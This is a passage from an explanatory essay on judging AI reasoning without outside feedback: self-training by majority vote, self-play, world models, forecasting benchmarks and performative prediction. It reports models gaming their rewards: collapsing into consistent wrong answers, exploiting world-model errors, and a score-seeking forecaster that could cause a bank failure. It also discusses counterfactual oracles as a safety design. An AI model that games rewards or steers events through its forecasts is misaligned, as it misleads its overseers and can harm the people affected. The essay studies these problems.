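
independent samples. With a correlation of 0.3, eleven samples are worth fewer than three. The formula is only a rough guide for votes, but it explains why asking a model a hundred times may not help much more than asking it ten times.

### Rewarding the majority

Some researchers use the vote to train the model, so nobody has to know the right answer. The model answers a question several times, and each answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward. This makes the majority answer more likely, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

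Suppose there are 100 two-answer questions, and the model starts with a 60% chance of being right on 70 of them and a 40% chance on the other 30. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training continues until it always gives the answer it originally favoured, it will be right on the 70 and wrong on the 30, raising its accuracy to 70%. If it instead starts with a 60% chance on only 30 questions and a 40% chance on the other 70, the same training lowers its accuracy from 46% to 30%. The model becomes completely consistent in both cases, so we can't tell from its consistency whether its accuracy has risen or fallen.

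This leaves out any effect that practice on one question has on another. It also makes the method look worse than it often is, because most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers. If a model is right only 30% of the time but its mistakes are scattered over dozens of different numbers, the right answer will still win the vote, and training can then make the model give that answer much more often.

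Majority-vote training rewards a model for agreeing with itself, though, which it can do without solving anything. If it answers "7" to every question, every vote is unanimous. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found something like this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Majority-vote training at first improved their models about as much as training on correct answers, but with enough training, performance collapsed as the models learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right.

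A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the votes, either. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on a standard set of mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding majority-vote answers raised it by 27.1, and giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they probably made the model use skills it already had. They worked much less well on models from other families. An experiment on Qwen models therefore needs a random-reward comparison before we can attribute the improvement to the vote.

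### A model that sets its own problems

In *AERO*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) went further and supplied no questions either. One model invents problems, solves them and criticises the solutions. In each of five rounds, it wrote 1,000 problems and attempted each one 16 times.

The system keeps only problems of moderate difficulty, which it measures by how much the model's answers vary. It calculates the entropy of the answers (the uncertainty, in bits, about which one the model will give), divides it by the maximum of 4 bits, and keeps problems that score between 0.3 and 0.7. If eight attempts give one answer, four give a second and four give a third, the entropy is 1.5 bits and the score is 0.375, so the problem stays. If the attempts split evenly between two answers, the entropy is 1 bit and the score is 0.25, so the system drops the problem as already mastered, even though the model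 is as likely to give one answer as the other.

For each problem it keeps, the system takes the two most common answers and asks the model to solve the problem again twice, telling it each time that one of those answers is probably wrong. If both new attempts reach the same result, the system uses that result as the training label. Otherwise, it discards the problem.

This is a harder test than a vote, because the model may change a careless answer when told the answer is wrong. But the same model makes both new attempts, so if it has learned a law of physics incorrectly, it can return to the same wrong answer both times.

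Across nine tests, average accuracy rose by 4.57 percentage points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 5.10 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The larger model went from 89.1% to 95.8% on GSM8K. Gao and colleagues also checked the labels produced with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

| Round | Majority-vote labels that agreed with DeepSeek-R1 | AERO labels that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 72.3% |
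| 2 | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 43.3% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 50.9% |

By the last round, almost half of AERO's labels were probably wrong, though this is an estimate because DeepSeek-R1 makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues plausibly attribute the decline to the problems getting harder. If so, the model had worse guidance on the problems where it most needed help. Labels that are wrong half the time can still be useful if the model's own answers are wrong more often.

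When Gao and colleagues trained all three roles on data from the same round, mathematical performance eventually fell below that of the untrained model. They attributed this to the model having already learned to solve the problems it was about to study. Delaying the solving and criticism data by one round prevented the decline, but the gains still levelled off by the fifth round, especially in a smaller Llama model.

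Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 45.7% before training, 48.5% after training with AERO's check, and 46.9% when a majority vote replaced that check. So most of the improvement depended on AERO's check. But the scores after training are the best from any of the five rounds, and finding the best round requires testing the model on questions with known answers, so someone without those answers wouldn't have known when to stop.

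These results don't conflict with the data-processing inequality. A model trained on millions of pages of mathematics holds far more information than it uses in a typical answer, and further training on the answers its own attempts agree on can help it use more of that information. But if most of those pages contain the same mistake, its attempts will probably agree on the mistake too.

### When the rules are the reality

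AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, learned almost entirely from its own games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play* (2017), David Silver and colleagues report that it started from random play, given only the rules of each game. Within 24 hours it could play chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go at a superhuman level.

AlphaZero's neural network estimates how a game will end from any position, as a number v between −1 and 1. The game's final result, z, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)². If the network gives a position 0.6 and the game ends in a loss, the error z − v is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6, and training lowers the network's estimates for similar positions.

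AlphaZero runs the same comparison loop entirely inside a computer, with no real board or human opponent, yet the result of a game can prove its expectation wrong. The golfer's imagined swing couldn't prove the golfer's expectation wrong, because the same model produced both the expectation and the landing point. In AlphaZero, the network produces the expectation, v, while the rules determine the result, z. The rules can't be wrong about chess because they define it. The program is therefore learning what follows from known rules, which thinkers can in principle do without looking at the world.

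A program with perfect rules can still fail to examine the positions it misjudges. KataGo, a very strong Go program, learned through self-play in much the same way. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to find KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mainly by getting KataGo to blunder in a kind of position that it misjudged. Human players could learn the trick too. Self-play had apparently not corrected this weakness, although Wang and colleagues found it through more simulation, without observing anything outside the game.

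### When the simulator has to be learned

Nobody has a complete set of rules for driving a car through a city or cooking a meal, so an AI system that plans such tasks by simulation has to learn a world model from examples. A world model is a program that predicts what will happen next. It is an internal model like the golfer's and can be wrong in the same way.

Planning makes a learned model's errors more harmful. In a racing game, for example, a model might wrongly predict that a car can pass through one thin section of wall. A planner searching for the fastest route will send the car through that section, because the route appears faster than any the car can actually drive. Most random routes would never touch that part of the wall, so the error might do little harm without the search.

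The effect appears even when the errors favour no particular plan. Suppose every plan is really worth 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a typical size of 1. The best of 10 plans will look as if it is worth about 1.5, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, but the chosen plan will still be worth 0. Comparing more plans makes the planner more optimistic without improving the result, and the planner can discover the overestimate only by trying the plan or seeing someone else try it.

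Errors also build up over time. A model usually learns from real situations, such as "the toy car was at 10 cm and a moment later it was at 20 cm". But when it simulates several steps, it starts each later step from its own last prediction. If it wrongly predicts 12 cm for the first step, it starts the second from 12 cm when the real car is at 20 cm, and its next error may be larger.

Erik Talvitie proposed a remedy called Hallucinated Replay in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (2014). It adds training examples that pair the model's predicted states with the real states that came next. Suppose the toy car was really at 20 cm after one step and 30 cm after two, but the model predicted 12 cm after one step. The model would be trained to predict 30 cm as the position after 12 cm, so that it learns to correct its error instead of carrying it forward.

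In this exercise, the model supplies an imaginary input, x, but the result used for the correction, y, still comes from the world. If y were another prediction, the correction would make the model's predictions more consistent with each other.

One drawback of the method is that the new example teaches the model something false about a car that really is at 12 cm, which would probably go to 22 cm. The method also works poorly where chance plays a large part. If an imagined coin lands heads and the real one lands tails, there is no mistake to correct. Talvitie's *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) analyses when the method is likely to help and gives performance guarantees for an algorithm in environments without randomness. It also shows that a model's ability to recover from its own errors predicts how well it will support planning better than its single-step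 accuracy does.

### Practising inside a recording

An agent can learn from a world model without acting in the real environment. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes one such agent, Dreamer 4. Its world model learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft, a video game in which players dig for materials and make tools. The agent then practised in the model's simulation of the game and never played the actual game during training. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it using only recorded data.

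Dreamer 4 is a serious counterexample to the strict claim, because it learned only from simulated consequences of its own actions and still acquired a skill that worked outside the simulation. But its world model learned from recordings that showed what happened when human players acted. The model needed only a small amount of video labelled with the players' actions to learn what those actions do, and it learned most of the rest from unlabelled video.

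An agent that learns this way depends on what other people happened to try. If no player ever poured water on lava, the model would have to guess the result from similar events, and an agent practising inside it could learn to exploit a wrong guess. Recorded actions can also mislead the model for the same reason the miller was misled. Suppose players dig mostly where they remember seeing diamonds, but the recording doesn't show what they remember. The model might conclude that digging is more likely to uncover diamonds than it really is.

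The agent could not have discovered such an error by practising longer in the same model. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in the real game, where it obtained diamonds in fewer than 1% of attempts.

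## Can a reasoner that changes nothing be judged by its outcomes?

Hafner and colleagues could test Dreamer 4 by letting it play the real game. Much reasoning never leads to an action that anyone could test this way. Suppose a forecaster writes on Monday that there is an 80% chance of rain on Friday, seals the note in an envelope and forgets about it. The note doesn't affect the weather, but anyone who opens the envelope on Saturday can compare the forecast with what happened.

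The "outcome" of a piece of reasoning can mean its effect, which is what it causes, or its resolution, which is how the question it answered turns out. A forecast of Friday's weather in a sealed note has almost no effects, but Friday's weather still shows whether it was right. When a golfer swings, the ball's landing point is both an effect of the swing and the resolution of the golfer's expectation. This may be why it seems natural to claim that a reasoner that changes nothing can't be judged by its outcomes.

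In the comparison loop, the forecaster supplies the expectation, observation of the sky supplies the result, and whoever reads the forecast compares the two. If Le Verrier had died on the day he posted his letter to Berlin, Galle could still have tested the prediction.

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) ran such a test on four AI models in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*. Before each of the tournament's 104 matches, every model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed an imaginary $100 bet. None of this could affect the players or the betting odds. After the match, each model received the final score and reflected on it. Without that last step, the models would have learned nothing from the match, but the researchers could still have scored their forecasts.

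### Scoring a probability

If it rains on Friday, a forecast of 80% was neither simply right nor simply wrong. The usual way to grade it is the Brier score:

(p − Y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 for rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

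The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose you believe the chance of rain is q but report p. By your own lights, your expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero when you report what you believe and positive otherwise. You can't change the second term, which reflects how uncertain the weather is. If you think the chance is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, reporting 0.7 or 0.9 gives 0.17, and claiming certainty gives 0.20. Using the plain distance between p and Y would reward exaggeration, because your expected score would be 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 for claiming certainty.

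A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8, and one person forecasts 0.8 and another 0.7. One time in five it stays dry, and the worse forecast gets the better score, a squared error of 0.49 against 0.64. The better forecaster leads by an average of 0.01 per question, but the lead on any one question typically differs from that average by about 0.08. It takes roughly 256 independent questions like this before the expected lead is twice the typical error in measuring it.

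### AI forecasters and people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. The following July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time.

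The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difference in questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone, with little updating, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute itself says that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

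The forecasting platform Metaculus has repeatedly compared bots with people, collecting new human forecasts each time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters has led a team of the ten best bots in all six seasons it lists, but the gap has nearly closed.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Statistically significant lead for the professionals |
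|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Human professionals still took the top four places that summer, ahead of every individual bot. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. On this evidence, the best AI systems are about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

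It is less clear how much of that accuracy comes from the systems' own reasoning. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and participants can see the price or crowd forecast from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than that price. No entry demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, came closest.

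Dominus also compared runs of the institute's own baseline models with and without the price, using a 100-point index on which always answering 50% scores 50. The typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.93. The price already reflects what other people have found out, so a good score on these questions doesn't show that a model could have worked it out for itself.

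### When the answer has leaked

Researchers could collect scores much faster by asking the model about past events, whose results they already know. But the model could repeat a result without forecasting it if its training data includes reports of the event, or if a web search turns up an article written afterwards.

Telling the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues showing that a model told to forget later events doesn't behave like one that never knew about them. For example, a model asked to pretend that it is 2019 might give the 2020 Olympics an oddly high chance of postponement and justify it with careful reasoning about the risk of an epidemic. A reader might not be able to tell from the answer that the model was drawing on what it knew about 2020.

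ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, as Epoch AI notes, and the World Cup test did the same. This approach requires waiting for the outcomes. Developers can also take a model whose training ended before an event, give it only documents from before the event, and have it forecast the event repeatedly under different instructions. A person couldn't do this, because they would remember the result between attempts. But a developer who keeps the instructions that worked best has used the answers to choose them, so a fair test of those instructions needs new questions.

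### Questions nobody can answer yet

Waiting isn't much use for checking a forecast about 2050, and other questions may never resolve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, we can't observe the effect of a victory. If they win, we see whether the market crashes but not whether it would have crashed anyway. The Weather Watcher had the same difficulty with the windmill. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

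When the answer is missing, we can instead ask several related questions and check whether the forecasts are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to an event A and 0.5 to A not happening. If the forecaster will bet at these odds, it should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A happens and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. A bettor who sells it both tickets receives $1.20 and has to pay out one dollar, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whatever happens. We can know this today even if A concerns the year 2050.

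Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 pass the test, but they may be much worse forecasts. If the real chance of A is 0.2, their expected Brier score is 0.65, while the inconsistent pair averages 0.33.

Replacing inconsistent forecasts with the nearest consistent ones does guarantee a small improvement in their average score. For 0.7 and 0.5, the nearest consistent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. If A happens, the average score falls from 0.17 to 0.16, and if A doesn't happen it falls from 0.37 to 0.36. So someone can make these forecasts slightly more accurate on average without knowing anything about A. But an individual forecast can get worse, as when A happens after its probability was lowered from 0.7 to 0.6.

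### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested a range of language models against ten such rules. They compared how badly each model broke the rules with its Brier score on questions that had since resolved. The models are old now, but the method is still useful. For each set of related forecasts, they calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting the inconsistency, much as the traders in "Logical Induction" exploit bad prices.

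The table shows the correlation between these guaranteed profits and the Brier scores. A correlation near 1 means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, and one near 0 means that consistency did not predict accuracy.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
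| P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The third rule may do best because it is harder to satisfy by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies the first two, as Paleka and colleagues point out, but it breaks the third because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

The correlation doesn't show that consistency makes forecasts accurate because, as the paper acknowledges, more capable models tend to be better at both. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions, not far below the figures for all ten rules together. When the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to fit particular rules, the forecasts followed those rules more closely, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other rules reliably improved.

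De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI forecasters "now understand probabilities add to 100%". A forecaster that understands this rule can still break it when it answers each question separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues found many such inconsistencies in the forecasts of a system based on GPT-5.1 and compared ways to remove them.

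| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules about adding up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.79% | −100% |
| Have a language model reconcile the forecasts without special training | +3.98% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same event | −6.57% | −41.54% |
| Have a specially trained model reconcile them, using the reasoning behind each | −9.32% | −86.12% |

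The second method removed every measured violation but made the forecasts less accurate, while the last method improved accuracy most despite leaving some violations. The last method wasn't a purely internal check, because Yuan and colleagues had trained the model partly on the results of earlier events. When the model didn't have access to the written reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.67%, so the reasoning seems to contain information about which of two conflicting numbers to trust.

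### Judging the steps

A judge who can read the reasoning may not need to wait for a result. Reading it can also reveal mistakes that don't show in the result, because bad reasoning sometimes gives a right answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out the two threes in 13/39 gives 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3.

How often this happens depends on how easy it is to be right by luck. Suppose 60% of a student's solutions use sound reasoning and get the right answer, and the other 40% are effectively guesses. On yes-or-no questions, half of the guesses are right, so a quarter of the right answers come from guessing. With ten equally likely options, the share falls to about 6%.

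*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared two ways of training language models on school mathematics. Outcome feedback is based only on whether the final answer is right, while process feedback is based on whether each step is right. Both led to similar numbers of wrong final answers, and outcome feedback needed less human labelling. Getting the steps right as well required process feedback or an automatic grader that imitated it. With the best methods, 3.4% of solutions with a right final answer contained a reasoning error, compared with 14.0% in earlier work.

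The paper recommends outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback mostly when there isn't. That seems sensible, but a person judging a step has to compare it with something. In arithmetic, that can be a rule, which a proof checker can also apply. But a judge who believes 7 × 8 is 54 will approve that answer and mark 56 as an error.

The steps of a forecast are harder to judge, because few rules determine how much weight a piece of evidence deserves. Suppose a model gives a government a 30% chance of falling this year. The judge can check that it has the right date for the budget vote and hasn't counted one poll twice. But if the model adds ten percentage points because the finance minister resigned, the judge needs to know how often governments have survived such resignations, and that knowledge comes from past cases. The judge can therefore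 assess the forecast before its outcome is known, but relies on earlier outcomes to do so. This approach also assumes that the written steps produced the number, and a model may write a sensible paragraph and then repeat a prediction market's probability.

### Forecasts that change the event

In the expected-score formula, the probability of rain, q, doesn't depend on what the forecaster says. That assumption is safe for rain. But if drivers read on a website that a bridge will be jammed at five o'clock, some will take another route and the jam may never form. When a forecast influences the event it is about, researchers call it performative prediction.

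The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made reliable economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), three later scholars replied that a forecast can take its own influence into account. Suppose the delay on the bridge, in minutes, is 30 minus half the delay the website announces. If it announces 30, the delay is 15, but if it announces 20, the delay is 20 and the forecast is correct.

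Such a forecast exists whenever the delay changes smoothly with the announcement. If the delay always lies between 0 and 60 minutes, an announcement of 0 can't be too high and an announcement of 60 can't be too low, so somewhere between them the announcement must equal the delay it produces. The argument fails if drivers react abruptly. For example, if everyone avoids the bridge when the website announces more than 20 minutes, and nobody avoids it when the website announces 20 or less, there may be no announcement that comes true.

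The website can look for the right number by correcting its errors, but this is riskier than it was for the golfer, because each correction also changes the traffic. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as two repeated steps, in which someone fits a model to the data and then using the model changes the data. In the example, if the website announces the previous day's delay each day, its announcements will go from 30 to 15, 22.5 and 18.75, and settle near 20. If drivers react more strongly, so that the delay is 60 minus twice the announcement, the right number is still 20, but a website that starts from 21 will announce 18, then 24, then 12, then 36. It would settle at 20 if it corrected only half of each error.

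A forecast can also make itself true, and then accuracy is no longer a good guide. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if a respected forecaster announces 10%, and a 99% chance if the forecaster announces 99%, because depositors will rush to withdraw their money. Each announcement matches the probability it creates. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would announce 99% and probably destroy the bank. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible in a certain sense, however the predictions affect events, but also that such predictions are often undesirable.

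The forecaster's record might look excellent, but the record alone wouldn't show whether the forecaster had foreseen the failures or caused them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention, in the same sense as turning the windmill by machine. One of its examples is the property website Zillow, whose price estimates affect what houses sell for. Zillow could measure this effect by tossing a coin for each house, publishing the estimate only on heads, and comparing how close the two groups' sale prices came to the estimates. If sale prices were closer in the published group, the difference would be due to publication.

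### An answer that nobody reads

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong built a similar idea into the design of a question-answering system, which he called a counterfactual oracle. As *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes it, the system writes its answer, and then with some small probability an "erasure" occurs. In that case no person sees the answer, and an automatic judge later compares it with what happened and rewards the system accordingly. If no erasure occurs, the system gets a reward of zero whatever it has written, and only then do people read the answer. Its reward is

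R′ = I × R

where R is the score for accuracy and I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The system has to answer before it knows whether anyone will read the answer. Only erased answers can be rewarded, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer. If asked about the bank, it gains nothing by saying 99%, because an answer that depositors never see can't start a run. It should say 10%, or whatever the chance of a run is without an announcement. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram, in which no path leads from the answer people read, through its effects on the world, to the system's reward.

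This removes the system's incentive to steer events through its answers, but the answers still have effects. If the oracle gives a dam a 60% chance of failing and engineers then repair it, the dam holds. This outcome doesn't count against the forecast, which was about the case where nobody had read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that a good warning should prevent what it predicts. But then nobody can score the answers people use. People have to trust those answers because the erased ones were accurate.

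Building that trust is slow. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, collecting the 256 scored forecasts needed to tell 0.8 from 0.7 takes about 25,600 questions. Occasionally the system will erase the answer about the dam. The method also doesn't help with forecasts for 2050, because the judge can't score a forecast until the result is known.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes erasing answers only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. No real warning is lost, but the system then depends on its own model of what would happen if nobody read the answer. If that model is wrong about the dam, an imagined erasure won't reveal the error, because the same model predicts what happens after the erasure.

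### Is any answer without effects?

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says that performative effects occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. This claim is too strong if it includes the sealed envelope, and probably also if it includes one person privately reading a forecast of a national election. Any answer someone reads does have some effect, if only on what the reader believes, but the effect matters for scoring only if it influences the predicted event. Someone who reads that there will be a solar eclipse on Thursday may book a train to see it, but the booking has no effect on the eclipse.

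The order of events also matters, because a judge who opens the envelope on Saturday can't affect Friday's weather by reading the forecast. The score may still have effects, since a developer might use it to train the next version of a model or to decide which version to sell. These effects don't compromise the test of the forecast already made, but they give the next version an incentive to score well. Someone deciding on Monday whether to cancel Friday's picnic would also have to open the envelope before the test is over.
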